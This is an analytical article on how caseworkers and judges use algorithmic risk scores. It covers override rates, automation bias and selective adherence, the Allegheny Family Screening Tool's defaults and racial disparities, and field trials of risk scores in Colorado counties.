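# Caseworker discretion, overrides and rubber-stamping with algorithmic decision aids

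## Caseworkers, decision aids and what an override rate measures

Public agencies decide whether to investigate a family, pay a benefit, sanction a jobseeker or release someone before trial. Officials traditionally made these decisions from a file, an interview and a rulebook. Many agencies now also give them a decision aid, software that supplies a score, category, recommendation, summary or draft before the official decides. The agencies say that a human still makes the decision. An override occurs when that person departs from the tool's recommendation. The override rate on its own is poor evidence of whether the human check is real, partly because of the conditions in which caseworkers do their daily work.

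### The officials and their discretion

The political scientist Michael Lipsky coined the term "street-level bureaucrat". In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he used it for public employees, such as caseworkers, police officers, teachers and lower-court judges, who deal directly with citizens and have considerable discretion in applying rules to them. Discretion is the freedom to choose among outcomes that the rules permit. Lipsky argued that these workers' choices, added together, are the policy that citizens actually receive.

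Writing more rules does not remove workers' discretion. According to Lipsky, welfare regulations were so long and changed so often that workers could enforce them only selectively. Many situations are too complicated for a script, and the public also wants officials to respond to the particular person. Lipsky added that discretion persists because it supports workers' self-respect and clients' belief that workers can help them, both of which lend the welfare state some legitimacy.

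Workers have too few resources for the task, and when an agency adds more, demand grows to absorb them. Goals are vague or in conflict, good performance is hard to measure, and most clients have nowhere else to go. One observer whom Lipsky cites watched a criminal court dispose of 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less. Workers in this position invent shortcuts. One that Lipsky listed is "rubber-stamping", in which a worker accepts someone else's judgment to save the effort of making an independent one. In 1980 that judgment came from a colleague, as when judges informally left sentencing to probation officers. With a decision aid, rubber-stamping means approving the tool's output without an examination that could have led to a different decision. Short time and heavy caseloads encourage both forms.

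### Where discretion goes when the computer arrives

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that computer systems move discretion from front-line officials to system designers. Their main case is the Dutch student grant. Officials once had enormous freedom in awarding it. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, and they gave a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. The ministry began to mechanise the work in the mid-1960s, and each automated step forced it to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for assessing each application, but in practice "they merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision. A 1986 statute set out the assessment in detail. Clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials, and a person looked at a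 case only if the student objected.

Bovens and Zouridis call the middle stage a screen-level bureaucracy, where humans keep a partial role in individual cases, and the last stage a system-level bureaucracy, where they have none. In the last stage, a designer has to choose what a vague term means, and that choice applies to everybody. For instance, the designers of the student-grant system had to turn the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation.

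The claim covers only large "decision-making factories" that apply if-then rules to thousands of similar cases. Its authors left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. The trend continued in the factories, and by 2014 a computer decided 77% of Dutch child-benefit applications, according to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020). The chapter also reports later research that found discretion hidden at the front line after it had supposedly disappeared, and notes that officials in legally complex fields can still control what they enter into the system.

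Lipsky had already recorded this kind of workaround in a system run on paper. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority tried to end staff discretion by offering applicants places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Staff who wanted to favor certain applicants stretched the exceptions and coached them on how to qualify as emergencies. Child welfare caseworkers have ample opportunity to do something similar. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), based on two years of observation at an American agency, reports that caseworkers themselves collect the information about families and enter it into the algorithms. A caseworker who adjusts an entry until the score matches her own view has in effect overridden the tool, but no log will count it as an override.

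### Four forms of decision aid

The simplest aid is a risk score alone, a number or category that ranks a case by the predicted chance of a specified event, and the worker draws the conclusion. Other aids recommend an outcome. The Public Safety Assessment, which some American judges see at bail hearings, scores the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release without a deposit.

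A default is stronger still, because it takes effect unless the worker changes it, and an agency can make changing it harder. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how a child-abuse hotline worker in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, needs a supervisor's approval to close a report without investigation when its risk score falls in the top band. The newest form of decision aid is the AI-drafted decision, in which a language model writes findings, reasons or an outcome for an official to approve or edit.

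The override rates these forms produce are not directly comparable. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of cases in which the tool made a recommendation. If a tool makes recommendations in only 100 of 1,000 files and staff reverse 20 of them, the rate is 20%, even though staff reversed the tool in only 2% of all files. When a tool gives only a score, staff have nothing to override until someone sets a threshold, such as 15 out of 20, and the rate changes with that threshold. Where staff need a supervisor's approval to depart from a default, a low rate may reflect the trouble of asking. When the tool produces a draft, the rate depends on which edits count as overrides, because an official may rewrite the reasons without changing the outcome.

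### Ways of going wrong

Automation bias covers two kinds of error, which Skitka distinguishes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the tool did not detect it. A commission error is following a tool's wrong directive without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. A hotline worker makes an omission error by closing a report because the score is low, though the caller described an injury. The worker makes a commission error by opening an investigation because the score is high, though the file plainly contradicts it.

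Skitka's team had 80 undergraduates perform a simulated flight task in which they watched gauges and followed a map. Half had a monitoring aid that was right 94% of the time, and the experimenters told them that the aid could fail but the instruments could not. The aid failed to flag six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. At six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. They did so even though they estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, well below the actual figure, so general wariness of the tool gave little protection. Students with the aid still gave more correct responses over all 100 events (88.67 against 83.68), so an aid can cause new errors and still be worth having. Undergraduates in a flight simulation are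 very different from caseworkers, so the study is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in an office.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means giving a tool's output less weight than its accuracy warrants, often after seeing it err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after both make the same mistake, and that they avoid the algorithm even after watching it outperform the human. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the two literatures developed around different tasks. Most work on automation bias concerns cockpits, plant controls and medical diagnosis, where someone could in principle establish the truth at the time. Work on aversion mostly concerns forecasts, which include risk scores for families and defendants and will sometimes be wrong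 whoever makes them.

A caseworker may ignore a score without being averse to it. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that the child-welfare score measures one risk, while the worker must also weigh the content of the call, recent investigations and available resources. Agencies do not expect workers to follow the score every time.

Selective adherence, which means following a tool only when it agrees with one's prior view or stereotype, is harder to see in override rates. In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock predictive-policing system, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgment, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. An officer like that may have an unremarkable override rate even though the tool never changes the officer's mind.

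### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Reviewers with the same override rate can differ widely in how often their overrides are right. In an invented example, a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and two reviewers each override 50, a rate of 5%. The first picks cases at random. Since one recommendation in ten is wrong, about 5 of the 50 overrides correct an error and about 45 turn a right answer into a wrong one. The second reviewer reads the files, corrects 40 errors and creates 10.

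| | No reviewer | Random reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| Errors created | 0 | 45 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 100 | 140 | 70 |
| Share of the tool's errors caught | 0% | 5% | 40% |
| Share of overrides that were right | none made | 10% | 80% |

The last two rows are the better measures. Both count corrective overrides, which replace a wrong recommendation with a right decision. Let W be the number of wrong recommendations, V the number of overrides and C the number of corrective ones. The share of errors caught is C/W, and the share of overrides that were right is C/V. In a yes-or-no decision, the reviewer leaves W − C of the old errors in place and adds V − C new ones, which makes W + V − 2C wrong decisions. This total is lower than W only when C is more than half of V, so a reviewer reduces the number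 of wrong decisions only if most of the overrides are right.

This standard is demanding. A reviewer who got 15 of 50 overrides right would be right three times as often as someone overriding at random, but would still raise the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 120. The share of overrides that are correct and the share of errors that are caught also need to be read together. A reviewer who makes a single, correct override has a perfect record on overrides but misses 99 errors, while one who reverses all 1,000 recommendations catches every error but leaves 900 people with the wrong decision.

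The arithmetic gives every error the same weight, but errors are seldom equally bad. If an agency cares more about mistakenly stopping a disabled person's income than about paying a month too much, or the reverse, it should give the worse error more weight in the total. When there are more than two possible outcomes, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another.

Excellent review can also produce a low override rate. If a tool is wrong in one case in a hundred, a perfect reviewer overrides 1% of its recommendations, but a reviewer who opens only one file in fifty might have the same rate.

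### Three comparisons

To fill in a table like the one above, a researcher needs to know which decisions were right. Studies use three comparisons to assess this, and each answers a different question.

Some studies compare an aided human with an unaided one, which tests whether an agency should give its staff the tool. Others compare the aided human with the tool acting alone, which tests whether the human adds anything. The careful reviewer passes the second test, with 70 errors against the tool's 100. But if the same person would have made only 60 errors without the tool, adopting it has made the agency's decisions worse. The two tests do give different results in practice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that people with AI did better on average than people without it, but worse on average than the better of the human or the AI working alone.

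Decisions made without an algorithmic aid provide a baseline for disagreement with it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment at a bail hearing. The judge's decision differed from the assessment's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in roughly a quarter when the judge had, a drop of about 5.6 percentage points. Most of the agreement in the aided cases would therefore have occurred anyway, and an observer who saw only those cases could not have told whether the judge was deferring to the recommendation or had independently reached the same decision.

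The third kind of study looks at what happened after overrides, such as whether families whose high scores a worker set aside later came back to the agency's attention. This design is the cheapest because it needs only the agency's own records, but it is also the most vulnerable to a gap in those records.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A decision often determines whether anyone learns if it was right, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. If a judge releases a defendant without bail, the court later finds out whether that person was arrested again, but if the judge imposes cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released without it. A lenient override can therefore embarrass the official who made it, while a severe one rarely can. Similar problems arise elsewhere. An agency finds fraud only in the claims it investigates, and an investigation that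 leads to help for a family may prevent the event that the score predicted.

A randomised trial can measure how a tool changes a judge's error rates, even though the rates with and without the tool are unknown. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 arrested people's cases with the tool and 1,000 without it, with cases assigned at random. Without the tool, 600 people are released without bail and stay out of trouble; with it, 620 do. Random assignment means that each group contains about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge therefore imposed about 20 fewer needless bails with the tool, though the trial can't identify who was spared. The opposite error, release followed by a new arrest, can be observed directly in both groups. The method assumes that the tool affects defendants only through the judge's decision. For the tool acting alone, it gives only upper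 and lower bounds, because nobody was released on the tool's recommendation when the judge disagreed.

In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The tool alone did worse than the judge, mainly because its recommendations would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

Missing outcomes make work harder for reviewers as well as researchers. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) draws on evidence that people who learn the correct answer after each case get better at judging both their own accuracy and the AI's. A hotline worker who closes a report may hear of that family again only if somebody else calls, and a benefits officer who wrongly refuses a claim may not find out unless the claimant appeals.

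## Allegheny County's child-welfare screening score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool at its child-abuse hotline since August 2016. The tool was the first of its kind in child welfare, and the county has let several research teams analyse its records and watch its staff at work. As of October 2026, the county still used the tool, according to its Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

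### What the score predicts

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation of child abuse. Most calls, however, allege neglect or some other risk short of abuse. For these, staff decide whether to screen the referral in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. The figures below all concern these discretionary referrals.

A call screener questions the caller, looks up the family in the county's linked databases, runs the tool and recommends an outcome to a supervisor, who makes the decision. The tool's developers built the model from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014, according to a 2024 research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. They used about 800 items of administrative data, such as earlier referrals, jail and court records and use of mental-health services. Race is not one of the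 predictors. For each child in the household, the model estimates the chance that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years. It converts this estimate to a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household.

The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and it displayed whichever of the two scores was higher. The county later dropped the prediction of new reports because people can call repeatedly about a family for reasons other than serious abuse or neglect.

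Removal is an imperfect measure of harm. The county's web page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the model was trained on court-ordered removals, which depend on investigators' and judges' decisions as well as on what happened to the child. The county does withhold the score from investigators, so the score cannot directly influence the removal decision.

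### Defaults at both ends of the scale

Under the original rules, a removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in", though a supervisor could still screen the referral out after documenting the reasons. For other referrals, staff saw a score but no default decision.

The county has changed these rules several times. In November 2018 it added a "low-risk protocol", which sets the default to screening out. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, report that this protocol first covered families with a score below 10 and no child under 12. In October 2019 the county extended it to scores up to 12 and families with no child under 7. By 2024 a score of 18 to 20 triggered a "high-risk protocol" if the household included a child under 16, and the screener saw that label instead of a number.

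The low-risk default is easier to leave than the high-risk one, because screening a family in does not require a supervisor's explicit approval.

### How often supervisors override the high-risk default

Published override rates for the mandatory label range from 21% to 39%. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives its own count in a footnote to its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Three research teams with access to county records give other figures: De-Arteaga and colleagues; Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*; and Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. The two lead authors named Cheng are different people. The county's 2024 review adds a figure from a paper by Chouldechova and colleagues (2018).

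| Source | Period | What it counts | Screened in | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County Department of Human Services | Dec 2016 – Nov 2018 | Referrals marked for automatic screen-in | 61% | 39% |
| Cheng and Chouldechova | Dec 2016 – July 2018 | 1,494 referrals that displayed the label | 63% | 37% |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Aug 2016 – Dec 2017 | Cases that displayed the label | 66% | 34% |
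| Chouldechova and colleagues, as the county reports them | Not given; published 2018 | Mandatory screen-ins | about 75% | about 25% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Aug 2016 – May 2018 | Children whose corrected score qualified | 79% | 21% |

The top three rows agree fairly well, and all count cases in which staff saw the label. The override rate is higher in the later periods, which could mean that supervisors grew more willing to override. But the periods overlap and the teams excluded different referrals, so this may not be a trend. The figure of about a quarter must come from early in the tool's use, given its publication date.

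The 21% figure is the least useful of the five. It is based on children rather than referrals, and on labels assigned from scores that researchers recalculated later, so it includes cases in which staff never saw the label. The county also replaced the underlying dataset in 2022, and with the new data the overall share of children screened in fell by about ten percentage points. The true override rate for those years was probably between a third and two-fifths.

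Overrides were nonetheless a small part of the hotline's work. Cheng and Chouldechova had both the displayed and the corrected score for 14,475 discretionary referrals. The label appeared on about a tenth of these referrals, and supervisors overrode it roughly 550 times, which is under 4% of all 14,475.

As in the Dane County trial, much of the agreement would have occurred without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that before the tool launched, staff had screened in 58% of the referrals that would have qualified as mandatory. After the launch the share rose to 71%, so the score and its default changed the outcome in perhaps one high-scoring case in eight.

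### What staff did when the score was wrong

A software fault in the tool's first years lets researchers examine whether staff departed from the score in the right cases. Some of the database queries that fed the model returned zero when the true value was higher, so a parent with several earlier referrals could be scored as having none. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, screeners did not know about the fault, and the county did not fix it until February 2019.

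De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff saw with the scores the model produced from corrected inputs. Most pairs were equal or close. A few differed for a legitimate reason, such as a later change in who the alleged perpetrator was. The researchers excluded referrals that had no score, that the law required staff to investigate, or that concerned families already under investigation. That left 11,802 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017, covering 27,575 records of individual children.

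Some of these referrals displayed the mandatory label by mistake. Supervisors were more likely to override these mistaken labels (43%) than mandatory labels overall (34%), but they still sent 57% of the wrongly labelled cases for investigation. Not all of those investigations were mistakes, since a family with a correct score of 16 may still need a visit because of what the caller described.

Staff coped much better with scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. Referrals that should have carried the mandatory label went to investigation at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

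The investigators' findings support these choices. They never saw any score, yet they opened a case for more than half of the underestimated referrals that staff had screened in from the 11-to-15 band, compared with 15% of the other referrals in the band. Nobody knows what investigators would have found in the referrals that staff screened out.

De-Arteaga and colleagues' main explanation is that staff never lost access to the original records. The fault corrupted the model's inputs, but the databases that screeners consulted still held the right information. Screeners had also heard the call, and they had time to look things up, since a call and its write-up took 25 to 35 minutes on average. The tool displayed only a score, without the data behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying those data might have helped staff spot the false zeros, or might have led them to trust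 the summary and stop opening the files.

Screeners' decisions followed the facts more closely than the faulty score, which is what families needed, but the data do not show that anyone noticed an error. A screener who decides to investigate after reading a long history of referrals will appear to have corrected a low score even if she barely looked at it. Nobody noticed the fault itself for a long time, although staff worked with its results every day.

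The study is also retrospective, so the researchers could not assign wrong scores at random or withhold records from some screeners to compare their decisions. Cheng and Chouldechova found that the errors were unevenly distributed, with displayed scores more often too high for white children than for Black children. After adjusting for the details of each referral, they still found that staff compensated far more for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Compared with referrals that had correct scores, staff were about 12 percentage points more likely to screen in those with underestimated scores, but only about 4 points less likely to screen in those with overestimated scores. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit.

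### Newer staff, guesswork and pressure

All the screeners working when the score was launched had learned to make these decisions without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would do as well when the score was wrong. Cheng and Chouldechova examined 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019 and compared 11 screeners who had worked both before and after the launch with 16 who had started after it. They also looked at 49 temporary workers.

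Newer regular staff followed the score slightly more closely than veterans did. For otherwise similar referrals, each extra point on the scale was associated with a rise in the probability of screening in of about 0.8 percentage points for veterans and 1.1 for newer screeners. From the bottom to the top of the scale, that adds up to about 15 points for veterans and 21 for newer staff. Experience made no clear difference to how staff handled the faulty scores, which is mildly reassuring, although the newer screeners worked beside veterans and under supervisors who made the final decision. The study measured only how closely people followed the score, not which group decided better.

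Screeners of every kind had to guess at how the tool worked. Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed them, and the county's 2024 review summarises the results. Despite training, staff did not know which data the model used or how much each item counted. Some reran it with slightly altered entries to see how the score changed, and one asked a visiting researcher to explain it.

Such guesses can go out of date. In a July 2021 interview, a caseworker told Cheng and colleagues that a poor family on welfare would score higher than a comparable family with private insurance, but the tool had stopped using public-assistance data in November 2018. The caseworker could still have been partly right, because the model kept other records that are more common among poor families, such as use of public mental-health services.

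Staff did not need to understand the model to recognize when a score was a poor guide to a referral. In one case that Cheng and colleagues observed, a family had a score of 20 because of its long history with public services. The caseworker wanted to screen the referral out because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would have served no purpose. In another case, the tool applied the low-risk label to a mother who was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The caseworker considered the allegation serious, knew of a similar earlier report and said she would override the label.

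Some of the screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They also thought managers discounted their feedback. Supervisors still rejected a large share of mandatory screen-ins, but the override rates don't include cases where a screener doubted a label and let it stand.

### Two comparisons on race

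About half of the county's discretionary referrals involve a Black child, though Black residents make up less than 14% of the population. Staff also screen in referrals about Black children at a higher rate than those about white children. Researchers disagree about how the tool affects these disparities, mostly because they compare the staff's decisions with different baselines.

Cheng and colleagues considered a hypothetical policy in which the tool decided alone, screening in every child with a score of 15 or more, the point at which the display changed from medium to high risk. The gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points in the decisions staff made. In April 2022 the county told the researchers that it used different data and exclusions for its own analyses, and sent them a new dataset. *Extended Analysis of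 "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats every calculation with the new data.

| Share of children screened in | Original analysis: Black / white (gap) | Re-run: Black / white (gap) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, hypothetical | 71.0% / 51.0% (20 points) | 67.9% / 50.0% (17.9 points) |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% / 52.8% (9 points) | 50.2% / 43.1% (7.1 points) |
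| Staff before the tool | 52.5% / 41.2% (11.3 points) | 50.5% / 42.7% (7.8 points) |

The main finding held in the re-run, where staff with the tool still had a much smaller gap than the tool alone. In the original analysis, this was true at every cut-off from 10 to 20. The tool had also been more accurate than the staff at predicting removals and new referrals in the original analysis, by 51.0% to 46.5%, but the staff were more accurate in the re-run, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which was more accurate.

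In interviews, staff said the tool scored families too high when they had a long record with public agencies, which is more common among Black families in the county. Most said they were judging each family's situation as a whole, and that any effect on the racial gap was a by-product. But five caseworkers said they took race into account, because they thought people were quicker to report Black families.

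Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the tool-alone policy as "purely theoretical", since the county never meant the tool to work without people. They compared decisions on 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019, before and after the tool's launch. Before the launch, staff screened in referrals involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving white children. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among referrals with similar details and the same score, the gap was 6.4 points before the launch and shrank by 3.1 points.

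A researcher who co-wrote the tool-alone study asked, on the blog of the University of Minnesota research lab GroupLens, how a tool with more unequal recommendations could make people's decisions less unequal. An invented example shows how. Take 100 Black and 100 white children, of whom 60 Black and 40 white children have high scores. Screening in every high scorer and no one else would produce a gap of 20 points. Suppose that staff without the tool screen in 30% of low scorers of either race, 70% of Black high scorers and 60% of white high scorers. That makes 54 Black and 42 white children, a gap of 12 points. Then the tool is introduced, with screening in as the default for high scores, and staff begin to screen in 70% of white high scorers too. The totals become 54 and 46, and the gap of 8 points is smaller than either the tool or the staff would produce alone.

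Something like this seems to have happened in the county. Rittenhouse and colleagues found the largest change among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, where the racial gap fell by 6 points, or 65%. They attribute this to the default, which applies to high-scoring families of any race. The share of referrals that staff screened out but that led to a removal within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children, which suggests that staff had been missing high-risk white children in particular. However, investigations that led to no removal became more common in the same score range.

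How much the tool narrowed the gap depends heavily on the baseline years. In the re-run by Stapleton and colleagues, the gap fell only from 7.8 to 7.1 points. The two studies nearly agree on the gap after the launch, which was about 7.6 points in the Rittenhouse data. They differ on the gap before it, which Rittenhouse and colleagues measure from 2010 and Stapleton and colleagues only from January 2015. One study also counts referrals, while the other counts children. In the Rittenhouse data, the overall gap dropped sharply in the year of the launch and then widened again, but the improvement among high-risk referrals lasted.

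Two of the paper's three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped build the tool under contract to the county and still work with it on other projects. They disclose this, along with interests in a data-analytics company. Their involvement is a reason to look closely at the paper's assumptions, though it doesn't make the results wrong. One assumption is that no other change at the launch affected Black and white families differently. The authors write that, as far as they know, the timing was unrelated to other changes in screening. But the county's 2019 summary lists several changes that came with the tool, including new rules on which families must receive a preliminary home visit and a larger role for screeners in recommending outcomes.

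The evaluations the county commissioned from Stanford researchers face the same difficulty. The first found that the racial gap in opened cases narrowed, mainly because investigators opened more cases for white children. It found no evidence that individual screeners had become more consistent, but with only 11 screeners it could have detected only very large changes. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) studied a later version of the tool and found that racial differences had generally narrowed but not disappeared. They warn that they could not fully separate the tool's effect from changes in policy, or tell what would have happened without COVID-19. A randomised trial would have helped, but the county decided against one for practical reasons. Researchers later ran one in Larimer County, Colorado.

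### The critics and the county's reply

Critics such as the political scientist Virginia Eubanks and the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform fear that an agency short of money might let the tool decide alone. Others object that it predicts what agencies do to families rather than abuse itself, and that it was trained on records that reflect racial bias. In discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, participants said that such tools widen surveillance of families, and that the money would do more good if it went directly to families. Some critics reject the question of whether the tool is fair, because asking it leaves the child-welfare system itself unexamined.

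The Allegheny County Department of Human Services answers that staff always keep their discretion and that the tool has reduced racial disparities. According to its 2024 review, the concerns from the discussion groups "did not appear justified", since participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps and some of their complaints were about child welfare in general. The review also cites an 83% fall in the racial gap among the highest-risk referrals, but that figure comes from an earlier version of the Rittenhouse study, and the published figure is 65%.

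The county has the stronger argument about automation so far. Its supervisors have overridden the tool's strongest recommendation hundreds of times, and the tool has never made the decision alone. The county's answer on bias is weaker. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that even after the launch, staff were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to screen in a Black child than a white child with the same risk of later removal. They add that no screening tool can change who gets reported to the hotline. The objection about money concerns priorities, so a smaller racial gap in screening does not answer it.

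## Field trials of child-welfare risk scores in the western United States

In three western counties, teams could see a risk score for some referrals but not for others. This gives researchers better evidence of how scores affect decisions than they have from Allegheny County, where nobody knows what supervisors would have decided on the same calls without the score. The three counties' tools are related to Allegheny's and also predict removal from home on a 1-to-20 scale. They use no information from the current call. Unlike Allegheny, the three counties set no default for high or low scores. A small team considered the score along with other information and then decided whether to screen the referral in.

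These studies therefore cannot report an override rate. They tested whether decisions, or the children's health, differed when the team could see a score.

### A randomised trial in Larimer County

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports on a trial that ran in Larimer County, Colorado, from November 2020 to March 2022. Software showed the score for a randomly chosen group of households and hid it for the rest. Households that were reported again kept their original assignment. The analysis covers 4,681 children.

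On weekday mornings, teams of about five social workers went through the new referrals. Someone read the report of the call aloud, and someone else, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. The team then talked until everyone agreed on what to do. Managers encouraged the teams to check the score but left them free to ignore it. When a score was available, the teams wrote it in their notes at least 73% of the time.

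Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer later admissions for injury, a fall of 0.034 admissions per child from an average of 0.166. A difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect (p = 0.068), which is above the conventional 5% threshold. They also combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs, into a "harm index". It fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher among children who entered foster care during the trial than among the rest.

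The result on the index only just passes the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Before the trial, the authors registered the six kinds of visit as outcomes but did not specify how to combine them. All six fell in the full sample, but none of the falls was statistically significant on its own. Other ways of combining them give p-values from 0.045 to 0.10. The trial found no clear change in new reports or in removals, but it was too small to detect even a fairly large effect on removals. Earlier versions of the paper gave a larger estimate of the benefit. They also reported a highly significant narrowing of the health gaps between groups of children, which the authors have since traced to an error in their statistical calculation. The tool probably did some good, but the figure of 21% is too uncertain to rely on.

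The findings on race come from only 170 Black children, less than 4% of the sample. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children far more often than others. The gap is 43 percentage points in the regression but 60 in the paper's text. When teams could see the score, the gap shrank to about 2 points. Some of the groups had only about 23 children, so different decisions about five of them would change a group's rate by more than 20 points. Across all scores, the gap fell from 20 points to 7, but neither that change nor the result of the preregistered analysis was statistically significant. In Allegheny, the racial gap narrowed mainly because staff investigated more high-scoring white children. The Larimer data suggest that the gap narrowed there because teams investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, but confirming this would require a study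 in a county with more Black families.

### Would the score have done better alone?

Grimon and Mills conclude that the teams with the tool did better than the score alone would have. They could not test this directly because the county could not let the score decide. State law requires investigating some allegations whatever the family's history, and forbids investigating allegations that do not amount to abuse or neglect.

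The researchers took the children whose teams had no score and supposed that the agency had investigated the 30% with the highest scores, the same share that the teams investigated. Where this rule matched the team's decision, the child's hospital records already showed the outcome. For children whom the team investigated but the rule would not have selected, the researchers assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm, which favours the algorithm. For children who would have been investigated only under the rule, they reduced the harm that the children actually suffered by an assumed benefit of investigation, and repeated the calculation with larger and smaller benefits.

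For any benefit below one standard deviation, the teams with the tool did better than this best case for the algorithm, but the difference could be due to chance. For larger benefits, the two were about equal. A benefit that large is unlikely, since one standard deviation is roughly twice the gap between children in foster care and other children.

The authors' claim that people with the algorithm "outperformed either party on its own" is therefore stronger than their evidence. The teams matched an estimate for the score alone that used generous assumptions, which counts in their favour. But the estimate assumes that every investigation has the same benefit. If visits help high-scoring children more than others, the score alone could do better than this supposed best case. The comparison also depends on the trial's main health result, which is uncertain.

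A second calculation bears on whether the county should have required investigations of children with the highest scores, as Allegheny does by default. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams screened out, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team had no score and 0.1 above when it had one (p = 0.070). A default might have caught children whom teams without the score missed, but teams that could see the score seem to have found most of these children without a default.

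The comparison of who would have been investigated is the most secure because it needs no assumption about the benefits. Relying on the score alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without the tool investigated. Teams with the tool avoided most of that increase.

### Recorded meetings in Douglas County

The Larimer researchers had only the teams' notes. In Douglas County, also in Colorado, the agency videotaped meetings soon after it introduced its tool. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 referrals in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* They found two decisions that changed because of a high score.

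In one case, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker urged the others to reconsider, because nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team planned to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. The score was 20, and a worker said she was not comfortable with the decision. The team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed a joint investigation.

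The figure of two in 207 understates the score's influence because the 207 include referrals that teams discussed without a score. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see scores, and the tool produced no score for some reports that arrived after 5 pm.

Douglas County's procedure made the score unlikely to change a decision. Teams reviewed the family's history and the new report, discussed the case and reached an initial view before they opened the score. This took about 12 minutes per referral. If the score matched the team's view, someone would remark that it made sense and they moved on. The researchers never saw a worker question a matching score. This is close to selective adherence, although a team that had already decided was not following the score even when it matched.

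Workers paid most attention to very high and very low scores. They found the middle of the scale useless, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". They never discussed the predicted removal rates that the screen displayed for each score, which were under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20. A 12 looked neutral because it was near the middle of the scale, but its predicted removal rate was well below 50%.

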